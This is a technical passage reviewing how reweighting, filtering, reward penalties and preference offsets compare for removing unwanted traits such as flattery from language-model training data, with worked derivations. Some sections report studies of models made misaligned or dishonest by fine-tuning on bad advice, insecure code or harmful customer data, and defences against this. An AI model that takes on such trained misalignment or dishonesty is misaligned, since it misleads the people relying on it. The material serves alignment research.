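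These two requirements conflict. The first needs w_s = −0.48w_c and the second needs w_s = 0, so both hold only if w_c = 0, which means the model ignores c as well. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this conflict for methods that erase an attribute from a model's activations. If a yes-or-no attribute is associated with a yes-or-no label, activations that keep a linear signal for the label must also carry linear information about the attribute, either overall or among examples with the same label. They tested erasure on chest X-rays, with the presence of a chest tube as the attribute and a collapsed lung as the label. After overall erasure, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that erased within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost ability to predict the diagnosis from the activations.

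### From a constraint to example weights

Research on fairness provides a general link between constraints and weights. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most accurate yes-or-no classifier that meets a constraint on its average predictions, such as approving two groups of people at the same rate. It uses the Lagrangian, which is the classifier's error plus, for each constraint, the size of the violation times a multiplier λ.

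An average prediction is a sum over examples, so the added terms can be regrouped example by example. Each example then has a cost C⁰ for the prediction 0 and a cost C¹ for the prediction 1. Minimizing the total is the same as ordinary training with weights and labels

$$W_i = |C_i^0 - C_i^1|, \qquad \tilde y_i = 1 \text{ if } C_i^0 \ge C_i^1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The algorithm repeatedly raises the multipliers on violated constraints, recomputes the weights and retrains the model. Developers can use any training method that accepts weights, even one that wasn't designed to handle constraints. *Fair Regression* (2019) extends the approach to models that predict a number, by converting the regression loss into a classification loss.

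In the approval example, suppose the classifier predicts 1 for "approved" and must treat flattering and plain answers with the same label alike. Fairness researchers call this constraint equalized odds. Of the 500 approved answers, 450 are flattering and 50 are plain. The constraint adds δ to the loss for predicting approval on each of the 450. The adjustments must sum to zero, so it subtracts 9δ on each of the 50. A flattering approved answer then has a loss of δ if the classifier gets it right and 1 if it gets it wrong, so its weight is the difference, 1 − δ. A plain approved answer has a weight of 1 + 9δ. At δ = 4/9 the weights are 5/9 and 5, a ratio of one to nine. The rejected answers get the same weights with flattering and plain swapped, so the constraint produces the same weighting that solved the regression.

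A yes-or-no classifier is less sensitive to the exact weight than the regression was. Any relative weight between 1/36 and 4/9 on the 900 examples gives the same classifier, which follows c and ignores s. This range corresponds to filters that keep between 25 and 400 of the 900. A test that records only decisions could not distinguish these filters from the constraint, though the underlying scores would differ.

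An older method also produces the weights 5/9 and 5. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed reweighting data until group and label are statistically independent, to achieve demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates for the groups regardless of the label. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such weights correspond to equalized odds instead. For example, the classifier that follows c doesn't achieve demographic parity. It approves 74% of flattering answers and 26% of plain ones, because correctness and flattery go together in the data. On several real datasets, including income and bar-exam records, Agarwal and colleagues found that the older reweighting traded accuracy against fairness efficiently but often left large differences between the groups.

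Whether a reweighting matches a constraint depends on the constraint. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies a case in which errors in the training labels affect one group. Both reweighting and requiring equal true positive rates can recover the most accurate classifier for the uncorrupted data, but requiring equalized odds or demographic parity cannot.

The weights in this construction also come from solving the constrained problem, so a developer generally cannot specify them beforehand. The solution may be a random mixture of several classifiers, each trained with its own weights. Allowing mixtures guarantees that the constrained problem and the Lagrangian have the same optimum. For a single model, one fixed set of weights may not be enough.

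### When the weights turn negative

As δ rises towards 1, the weight on the flattering approved answers falls to zero, which amounts to deleting them all. Above 1, predicting approval costs more than predicting rejection, even though the raters approved. The formula then gives the example a positive weight again, but with the opposite label. This is a negative weight in another form:

$$-w\,\mathbf 1[h\neq y] = w\,\mathbf 1[h\neq 1-y] - w$$

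The last term is constant, so it does not affect training. *Mind the Gap* (2023) uses the same kind of identity to turn a problem with signed weights into a standard classification problem. A filter can set a weight to 0 or 1 but cannot make it negative.

Equalized odds did not require a negative weight here, but a stricter constraint on a weaker model does. Suppose the classifier sees only c, and the developer requires equal approval rates for flattering and plain answers. Because c is correlated with flattery, the classifier can comply only by ignoring c. The constraint applies an adjustment of δ to all flattering answers and −δ to all plain ones. For a correct answer, the advantage of predicting approval is 0.6 before the adjustment, and the constraint reduces it by 0.48δ on average, so the multiplier must rise until δ = 1.25. The 450 flattering approved answers are then relabeled "rejected"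 with a weight of 0.25, and the 450 plain rejected answers are relabeled "approved" with the same weight. The constraint has to counteract a useful feature, and its effect is no longer equivalent to removing examples of flattery.

The identity is exact only when the loss counts errors. With squared error, a negative weight rewards the model for moving its prediction further and further from the label, while a flipped label gives it a new target to stop at. With a language model's loss, −log p, a negative weight rewards pushing a response's probability towards zero, and that reward grows without limit. A response also has no single opposite to train on instead.

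Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, avoid negative weights by making an assumption about how the data went wrong. They suppose that unbiased labels once satisfied the constraints, and that the observed label probabilities are the closest ones to them (measured by KL divergence) with a given amount of bias. Under this assumption, each example's weight is proportional to

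$$\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(x,y)\Big)$$

where c_k is the function that defines the k-th constraint. An exponential is always positive, so no label ever flips. They prove that training with these weights is equivalent, for any loss function, to training on the unbiased labels, although with a different mix of inputs. They also give a practical reason to leave labels alone, which is that training on altered labels may count legally as using falsified data. The exponential never reaches zero either, so this weighting can approach deletion but not achieve it.

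### Balancing weights as regularization

A penalized regression implicitly gives each training example a weight. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2023) explains this for causal inference, where a typical task is to estimate how untreated patients would have fared with treatment. One approach fits a regression to the treated patients and applies it to the untreated patients. The other gives each treated patient a balancing weight, chosen so that the treated group's weighted average features resemble the untreated group's averages, and then uses those weights to average the treated patients' outcomes.

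Let Φ be the table of features with one row per example, Y the outcomes, and q the average features of the target group. If the regression has a penalty δ on the squared size of its coefficients (ridge regression), and the balancing problem has the same penalty on the squared size of its weights, both estimates are equal to

$$q\,(\Phi^\top\Phi + \delta I)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top Y$$

In the formula, the terms after q together give the regression coefficients, and the terms before Y together give one weight per example. Penalizing the coefficients more strongly is therefore the same as tolerating more imbalance between the weighted group and the target.

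In the approval example, take q = (1, 0), a correct answer halfway between flattering and plain. Ordinary regression predicts 0.28, which is its coefficient on c. This prediction is also a weighted average of cy over the 1,000 examples, with a weight of 0.68 where c and s are equal and 1.92 where they differ. These weights make the weighted average of cs exactly 0. An unlimited penalty on s makes the prediction ignore s, so the weights no longer need to balance it. Every weight becomes 1, and the average of cs stays at 0.48.

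Unlike the weights in a reweighted loss, these weights average the labels to produce a single prediction, and they change with q. The theorem shows that penalizing and weighting can be the same calculation, but it does not identify which examples to downweight before training a model for general use.

Combining a penalty with balancing weights can undo the penalty. Researchers often fit a penalized regression and then use balancing weights to correct its errors on the training data. Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that the result is again a single linear model. With ridge-type weights and uncorrelated features, each coefficient lies between its penalized and unpenalized values. If the weights balance the features exactly, the model is the unpenalized regression. This happened in their reanalysis of a well-known job training study, because an automatic procedure for choosing the weighting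 penalty set it to zero.

Negative weights appear here as well. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, derive closed-form expressions for the weights implied by several regression methods. In a health insurance example from *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023), an uninsured person with an income of $264,000 and four hospital visits has a large negative weight. Weights of one half and zero are easy to interpret, but it is hard to say what it means to count a person as −1. Negative weights also allow an estimate to fall outside the range of the observed outcomes.

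If the researcher forbids negative weights, some examples get a weight of exactly zero. Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that the estimate then uses the coefficients of an ordinary regression on the remaining examples. The restriction therefore filters the data, though which examples it removes depends on the penalty and the target q.

For deletion at random, there is a proof that deleting examples acts like adding a penalty. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, established this for a broad class of linear features, and Du and Patil (2024), in *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations*, extended it to other features and weightings. Suppose ridge regression on all n examples has penalty μ, and let d be its effective number of parameters divided by n. A model trained on k randomly chosen examples matches it,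 when the dataset is large, if its own penalty λ satisfies

$$(1-d)\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\Big) = 1-\frac{k}{n}$$

With d = 0.2, a developer who deletes half the examples needs 0.375 of the original penalty, and one who deletes 80% needs none. The match applies to fixed linear summaries of the coefficients. To match the prediction error as well, the developer must average many models, each trained on a different random subset. Du and Patil also tested the formula on features from pretrained image networks, where it accurately predicted the matching penalties.

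This penalty shrinks all the coefficients, not just the one on an unwanted feature. The proof also requires the weights on the training examples to be unrelated to the features, in a technical sense, whereas a filter for flattery chooses examples because of their features. In the approval example, deleting 800 examples at random from the whole dataset leaves the expected coefficients at about 0.28 and 0.67, but deleting 800 of the 900 examples in which s agrees with the label brings the coefficient on s to zero.

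### What deep networks violate

All the regression results assume that the features are fixed in advance. Bruns-Smith and colleagues allow very flexible features, including those of an idealized network of infinite width, but they exclude general neural networks. Du and Patil's tests train a ridge regression on the outputs of a frozen network. The theory is therefore close to what developers do when they train only a linear layer on frozen activations, but not when they fine-tune the network.

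When features are learned, the size of an activation no longer determines its effect on the prediction. Suppose an early layer computes the activation h = bs and a later layer multiplies it by a, so that flattery contributes a·b·s to the prediction. A penalty on h² depends on b but not on a, so training can divide b by 10 and multiply a by 10, which reduces the penalty a hundredfold without changing any prediction. This was impossible in the regression, where s had a fixed size. If weight decay adds a term μa², the smallest total penalty for a given product w = ab is 2√(λμ)|w|. The penalty then does limit the use of flattery, but it is proportional to |w| rather than w², so training produces a different model than a w² penalty would.

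Large networks can also have more parameters than training examples, and then many models fit the data perfectly. Every example has zero loss in all of these models, so they remain tied under any positive example weights. This is a problem for reweighting in large networks generally. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that balanced data may not help either. In one of its cases, s equals 1 in both training examples while the labels are 1 and 0, so s carries no information about the label. The perfect fit with the smallest weights, which gradient descent from zero would find, still gives s a weight of 1/3. Another case has two unwanted features, and removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

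The regression argument carries over more directly to some network designs. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts from a layer of concepts that people can name, such as the background of a photograph. When a user removes an unwanted concept, the method in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) converts the removal into example weights that make the concept independent of the label, then retrains the network. It might give a waterbird on grass much more weight than a waterbird on a beach. This generalizes the one-ninth weighting, and it requires a concept that is named and measurable.

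The Lagrangian argument also needs a constraint on predictions, whereas a feature penalty acts on activations. The penalty and the constraint would be closely related if the penalty removed all information about a concept. *LEACE* (2023), which describes the erasure method that He and colleagues modified, notes that a model's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. But the method guarantees only that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for standard losses such as squared error. The hidden states may still contain the concept in a nonlinear form.

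*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that this gap matters when a model chooses among more than two outputs. Under certain assumptions, a choice between two options cannot reveal a concept that linear erasure has removed, but a choice among three or more can reveal it completely. Suppose that an activation h is −2 or 2, equally often, when the answer should be flattering, and −0.5 or 0.5, equally often, when it should be plain. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor based on h has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But if the model chooses the highest of three scores, −h, 1 and h, it picks the middle option whenever the answer should be plain and one of the outer options whenever it should be flattering. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so a linear constraint on its activations gives no comparable guarantee about the text it writes.

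## Is giving an example less weight a milder form of deleting it?

In the regression example, weighting 900 examples by one ninth gave the same coefficients as deleting 800 of them. More generally, giving an example less weight acts like partly deleting it when the change is small and the model has settled at its best fit. This can fail for a network that trains until it fits every example. A weight of 0.1 may then lead to nearly the same model as full weight, while deletion leads to a different one.

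### Deletion as a small change of weight

Influence functions turn the dial into a formula. They are an old tool of statistics, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out the version for fine-tuning. Let θ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over N examples, and give example i a little extra weight ε:

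$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j}\ell_j(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the bracket is zero, whatever the value of ε. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_i=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is flat, moving the parameters costs little, so one example can shift them further. For a behavior f(θ), such as the average log-probability of a set of flattering answers, the chain rule gives the example's influence:

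$$I_f(i)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Example i already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting it means ε = −1/N, and multiplying its weight by w means ε = −(1 − w)/N. The predicted change in f is then −(1 − w)I_f/N. Within this approximation, reducing the weight is exactly a milder form of deletion. Halving the weight should have half the effect of deletion, and doubling it should have an equal and opposite effect.

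### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula gives a slope at full weight, and deletion may be a large change from there. Suppose a model learns only one number, the probability p of flattering, from 1,000 answers, 300 of which flatter. With weight w on those 300 answers, the loss is lowest at p = 300w/(300w + 700).

| Weight on the 300 answers | Exact p | Influence estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
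| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The estimate captures only 70% of the drop that deletion causes. For a single answer out of the 1,000, it would be accurate to within about 0.1%. The drop also gets steeper as weight is removed, with the first half of the weight accounting for 0.12 of the drop and the second half for 0.18.

The log-odds of flattery fall without limit as the weight w approaches zero, because log(p/(1 − p)) equals log(3/7) + log w. Each halving of the weight lowers them by 0.69, and a weight of zero sends them to minus infinity. At w = 0.01, the model still flatters about once in 230 answers, while after deletion it never does. This difference matters little for flattery but could matter a great deal for instructions on making a weapon.

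The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Language-model fine-tuning usually stops before that point, and a large network can have many equally good minima. H is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats the layers as if they did not interact.

### How training can outlast a weight

A different failure appears when the model can fit everything. Consider logistic regression on separable data, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly. Let m be an example's margin, the score in favor of its correct label. The loss is log(1 + e^{−m}), which is close to e^{−m} once m is large, and a weight w changes it to

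$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the margin. On separable data, the model can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins grow without limit and the fixed 2.3 matters less and less. A weight of zero is equivalent to adding infinity to the margin, so its effect doesn't shrink however long the model trains.

Suppose a classifier uses one measurement x of each answer and approves the answer when ax + b is positive. In the training data, raters rejected an answer at x = −1 and approved two others, at x = 1 and x = 3. The developer distrusts the approval at x = 1. The loss is e^{−m}, and b takes its best value for each slope a. The table gives the value of x at which the classifier switches from rejecting to approving.

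| Slope a | Full weight | Weight 0.1 | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1 |

Early in training, when the slope is small, a low weight has most of the effect of deletion. As the slope grows, the boundary moves back to halfway between −1 and 1, where it would have been at full weight. It moves slowly because the slope grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

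In 2019, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that example weights changed deep network classifiers early in training but lost their effect over successive passes through the data. In 2022, Runtian Zhai and colleagues proved that in linear models and very wide networks, weighted training ends close to unweighted training. Their proof allows the example weights to change during training, as long as they settle at positive values.

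Stopping training early preserves the effect of the example weights, and so does a strong enough penalty on parameter size. If either one holds the slope at 2, the boundary stays at 0.53. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the effect. Zhai and colleagues showed that the penalty does not help if it is too weak to keep the model from fitting its training data. The effect of a weight of 0.1 therefore depends on how long training lasts and how strongly the developer regularizes. Deletion puts the boundary at 1 in every row.

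The effect of weighting an example also depends on the loss function. If the loss fell off as 1/m² in the margin m, rather than exponentially, a weight would multiply the margin by a constant instead of adding a constant to it, and its effect would persist however large the margins became.

Language models can be in either situation. In the one-number model above, the prompts don't predict which answers flatter, so no setting fits all 1,000 answers and the weights always matter. But if the flattering answers all follow prompts in which a student sounds discouraged, a large network can learn to flatter discouraged students and nobody else. No other examples then counteract what it learns from the flattering ones, and over many passes through the data, a low weight mostly delays that learning. In a single pass, the model trains on each example only once, so a lower weight is likely to make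 a lasting difference.

### How much deletion does in a language model

Reducing an example's weight is of little use if even deleting it, which sets its weight to zero, changes nothing. Luo and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking at abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and took the 1,600 at each end of the ranking. Then they deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote them, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

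Deletion and doubling should have moved abstention in opposite directions. Neither reliably worked better than the same change to random examples, and some changes moved abstention the wrong way. Trying other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead, produced no steady trend. Each model saw the data only once, so the weights' effect could not have faded over repeated passes. A likelier explanation is that 2.5% of the data was too little to matter when the rest trained much the same behavior.

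Rewriting worked far better. Luo and colleagues kept each selected question and replaced its answer with a stock refusal. When they rewrote the examples ranked as most harmful to abstention, the 7-billion-parameter model declined 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%. Rewriting random examples raised the share only to 50%. Deletion only subtracts the old answer's gradient, while rewriting also adds the gradient of a new answer, in a direction the developer chooses. Giving the old example a weight between 0 and 1 cannot add that new gradient. However, the added refusals lowered the share of the model's refusals that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

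Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues found clearer effects from deletion in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and measured emergent misalignment on 44 questions, averaging over 12 runs for each condition. With all the examples, 45% of answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% left it close to 45%.

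Deleting a fifth of the data made a difference of only five percentage points, probably because the examples are redundant. Training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. So whether a developer deletes one group of examples or reduces its weight, the others can make up for much of its lost effect.

The same experiments show that examples of bad advice differ in how much misalignment they cause. When Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. A filter that labels every example "bad" discards this information. In a half-and-half mix of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly (0.9998, where 1 is perfect), while the influence scores were less accurate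 (0.917). Yet deleting the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with the classifier did. However, the influence scores are specific to a model, and rankings from other models generally worked less well.

### Grading the target, then deleting

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also use graded weights, but they apply them to the examples that define the behavior, not to the training data. Each definition consists of a question q with a response y⁺ that shows the behavior and a response y⁻ that does not. With p̄ as a response's probability adjusted for length, the pair's weight is

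$$\pi_q=\frac{\bar p(y^+\mid q)}{\bar p(y^+\mid q)+\bar p(y^-\mid q)}$$

A pair therefore counts for more if the model already leans toward the behavior on that question. The method uses these weights to average the difference between the two responses' gradients over all pairs, then ranks training examples by their influence on the result. The developer then deletes the highest-ranked examples outright.

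The researchers tested this on dishonesty caused by fine-tuning on insecure code or on wrong answers in maths and medicine. They ran each of 20 combinations of model, dataset and share of harmful data once. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations gives the following dishonesty rates.

| Examples deleted before retraining | Average dishonesty rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Random examples | 56.9% |
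| Chosen by a judge model | 57.0% |
| Chosen by an SAE feature for misalignment | 56.8% |
| Chosen by the PRISM ranking | 53.1% |

The judge model and the SAE feature did no better than chance here. But the harmful data had added little for a filter to remove, since the corresponding average was already 55.8% before any fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues removed the weights π from their method on the largest model, it became worse at picking out harmful examples in all eight settings. The weights therefore improved the choice of what to delete, but the experiments did not test whether giving the chosen examples partial weight would have worked as well as deleting them.

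### Weights that change during training

A more direct comparison comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, an unknown share of which may be harmful. The model trains on the customer's examples and, at the same time, on safe answers to harmful prompts. Each customer example has an adjustable number u, and its weight is

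$$w_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

so the weights always sum to 1. At each step, u changes in proportion to w_i times the gap between the weighted average loss and the example's own loss. An example with an above-average loss loses weight. Harmful examples contradict the safe answers, so their loss tends to stay high. As their weight falls, the model learns less from them, which keeps their loss high.

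The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1,000 customer examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were for classifying the sentiment of sentences. With learned weights, 1.2% of the model's answers to a set of harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 35.2% with a filter that used a judge model and 27.6% with a filter that looked for unusual activations. Learned weights also gave the highest accuracy on the sentiment task, at 93.7%, compared with 90.0% for the judge-model filter and 91.3% for the activation filter.

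These figures exaggerate the advantage of soft weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left 33.7% of answers unsafe, so the judge model's filter didn't help. The scheduler also had 1,000 safe examples to train on. When 30% of the customer data was harmful, mixing in those examples without weighting left 11.2% of answers unsafe, compared with 40.5% and 29.6% for the two filters. The fairest measure of what learned weights add is the further drop from 11.2% to 1.2%. Without the safe examples, learned weights left about 78% of answers unsafe. A good filter combined with the same safe examples might do as well as the weights did.

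The learned weights also ended up close to a filter, separating into a high group and a low group, with almost all the harmful examples in the low group. The proof about weights that settle at positive values may not apply here, because a weight can keep falling toward zero throughout the 20 passes of training. Hu and colleagues argue that learning weights is better than filtering because it doesn't require choosing a threshold or committing early to a yes-or-no decision.

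Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, combined the two operations to improve ability at a task, with no unwanted trait involved. At each step, their method picks a batch from a pool four times as large and then solves for the weights that bring the batch's combined gradient closest to the gradient of a target task:

$$\min_{w\ge0}\Big\|g_{\text{target}}-P\Big(\sum_i w_i g_i\Big)\Big\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

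P represents how the optimizer changes a gradient. Because the formula scores the sum, it can give less weight to two examples that teach the same thing, which scoring each example separately cannot do.

On a multilingual question-answering test, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 38.7 when trained on the full dataset, 46.9 with filtering alone, and 48.7 with filtering and weighting. Most of the benefit came from selecting the data, and the additional gain from weighting was smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.7 with weighting). When Wang and colleagues ignored the optimizer and matched raw gradients, adding weights lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.7. Allowing negative weights made training diverge.

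### When a partial weight is the better choice

If an example's benefit and harm were both proportional to its weight, a partial weight would never be better than both full weight and deletion. The developer should then keep the example at full weight if the benefit is larger than the harm, and delete it otherwise.

Giving examples less weight can work better than either deleting them or keeping them at full weight when the detector is unsure about a whole group. Suppose a model must learn a single number, how warm an answer should be, from 100 trusted answers and 100 doubtful ones. Each answer measures the right level with random error of variance 1, and there is an even chance that flattery has raised the level of all the doubtful answers by 0.2. Deleting the doubtful answers gives an expected squared error of 0.01, because only 100 noisy measurements remain. Keeping them at full weight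 also gives 0.01, because the possible flattery adds as much error as the extra data removes. A weight of one third gives 0.0075, the lowest error for any weight.

This advantage shrinks as the possible harm grows. If flattery might have raised the doubtful answers by 1 instead of 0.2, the best weight would be about 0.02, and deletion would be nearly as good. It also shrinks as trusted data becomes plentiful, because the doubtful answers then add less.

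The calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish the doubtful answers from the trusted ones. If the prompts reveal which answers are doubtful and training continues for many passes, the model can learn a different level of warmth for each kind of prompt, and the weight of one third mainly determines how soon it does. A developer who wants the partial weight to affect the final model has to limit training or regularize strongly enough to stop the model from fitting the doubtful answers. If the detector's confidence is high, or if even rare instances of the trait would be harmful, deletion is safer because its effect does not depend on when training stops.

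## Do the methods agree when they use the same detector on the same data?

Suppose a developer scores every response once with a frozen detector, then uses the scores either to penalize responses or to reweight them. In reward training, penalizing and reweighting can provably produce the same model, and as the penalty grows stronger, its effect approaches that of filtering. Bhalla and colleagues built their account of "explaining away" on this result. They also came close to testing it directly by using one set of scores for both a filter and reward shaping in four models. Both methods reduced the unwanted behavior, but by different amounts.

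The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, says the company is building these techniques into Silico, its platform for model developers. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the results, although it also acknowledges that two of the fixes were only partial.

### How a penalty changes the best possible model

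Reward training usually maximizes the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that the model writes. It is zero if the model has not changed, and β sets how much it counts. Without this term, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best model would give the single highest-scoring response every time. With it, the best model is

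$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. To prove this, one rewrites the objective as −βD_KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the first part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Subtracting λ times a detector score s from the reward adds −λs/β to the exponent, so the new optimum is

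$$\pi^*_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda s(x,y)/\beta}$$

The penalty thus reweights the responses of the model that ordinary reward training would have produced. Suppose that model flatters in 30% of its answers to each maths question, β is 1, and the detector scores flattering answers 1 and plain answers 0.

| Penalty λ | Weight on flattering answers | Flattery rate |
|---|---|---|
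| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% |

The one-number model in the previous section gives the same rates if its 300 flattering answers are given the weight w = e^{−λ/β}. A weight of one half therefore corresponds to a penalty of 0.69, and every weight between 0 and 1 has a matching penalty. A detector with graded scores gives each response its own weight.

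Korbak and colleagues illustrate the unlimited case with a model that must never curse. The target is the starting model with the probability of every cursing response set to zero and all the others scaled up by the same factor. A developer can sample from this target without training, by drawing responses from the starting model and discarding any that contain a curse.

### From responses to training examples

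The formula describes the responses a model produces, while a data filter acts on the examples the model learns from. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues derive counterparts of the formula for steering and inoculation prompting. For filtering, they give no formula and say only that deleting a concept from the data removes it from the reward.

The missing step is short for supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the developer draws responses from the ordinarily trained model π*, gives each one the weight w(x,y) = e^{−λs/β}, and fine-tunes a model on them. For each prompt, the weighted loss is

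$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y|x)\,w(x,y)\,\log\pi(y|x)$$

The weighted training loss is lowest when π(y|x) is proportional to π*(y|x)w(x,y), which is also the optimum under the penalty. If every weight is 0 or 1, training on this loss is the same as filtering the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same connection starting from reinforcement learning. Dropping the responses with negative rewards turns reinforcement learning into reward-weighted fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which every reward is 1.

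How closely the methods match depends on how the trait is spread over prompts. Because Z(x) is separate for each prompt, the penalty can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. Suppose ordinary training produces a model that flatters discouraged students in 99% of answers. A penalty of 3 lowers that rate only to 83%, while it lowers a rate of 30% to 2.1%. Filtering may instead delete every example with a discouraged student, because a finite dataset might contain no answers to them without flattery. How the model then treats discouraged students depends on what it learned elsewhere. The formula has no equivalent to removing a prompt.

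The methods also match only if the model can represent the target. Otherwise, supervised and reward training lead to different approximations of it because they minimize different divergences, as Korbak and colleagues note. Supervised training averages over the data, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something the data contains. Reward training penalizes the model less for ignoring part of the target, because it averages over the model's own responses.

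For the methods to agree, training must also get close to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) stresses that the result for reward training holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. According to work by Qin and Springenberg, summarized in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), supervised fine-tuning optimizes a lower bound on the reward objective that gets looser as the model moves away from its reference. Close agreement is therefore more likely after a little training than after a lot.

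The derivation for steering needs a stronger assumption. Bhalla and colleagues define a response's score as the amount by which adding the steering vector raises its log-probability. They assume that the unwanted part of the reward is proportional to this score, so that subtracting the score cancels it. The argument for inoculation prompting is similar, with a prompt in place of the vector. Neither argument shows that raters' liking for flattery has this form.

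The formula does not require Bhalla and colleagues' assumption that concepts are independent, because multiplying by e^{−λs/β} is correct for any score. Independence matters for the further claim that removing one concept leaves the others unchanged. Suppose half of a model's answers use bold type, and tables appear in 40% of those and 10% of the rest, or 25% of all answers. With a perfect detector, an unlimited penalty on bold type lowers the share of answers with tables to 10%, and so does filtering out the answers with bold type. In this case the two methods still agree when concepts are correlated, but both also make tables less common.

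### Preference pairs behave differently

Most of the experiments used DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. In DPO, the penalty is the offset inside the loss, and it matches reweighting in a different way.

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. DPO fits these odds by making βΔ equal to log 4, where Δ is the change in the log-odds of flattery since the start of training. Adding an offset of λ changes the condition to βΔ + λ = log 4. Multiplying the weight of the pairs in which raters chose the flattering answer by w instead changes it to βΔ = log 4 + log w. The two conditions are the same when w = e^{−λ}. With β = 1, the treatments compare as follows.

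| Treatment of the mixed pairs | Odds of flattery, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 4 times as high |
| Offset of 1.39 | Unchanged |
| Delete three quarters of the pairs that flattery won | Unchanged |
| Delete all the pairs that flattery won | Fall towards zero |
| Delete all mixed pairs | Unchanged |

The third and fourth rows use the same detector and delete the same kind of pair, but one returns flattery to its starting rate and the other trains the model against it. Deleting an answer from supervised data removes only what that answer taught. In preference data, deleting every pair in which the flattering answer won may leave pairs in which a plain answer beat a flattering one, and these train the model against flattery because no pairs remain to offset them.

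This calculation assumes that the model fits the raters' overall odds. A large network may instead learn to get every pair right, in which case the effect of a fixed offset fades, as the effect of the fixed example weight did in the previous section. Bhalla and colleagues trained for a single pass with a very small step size, which makes the offset's effect more likely to last.

### One set of scores, two methods

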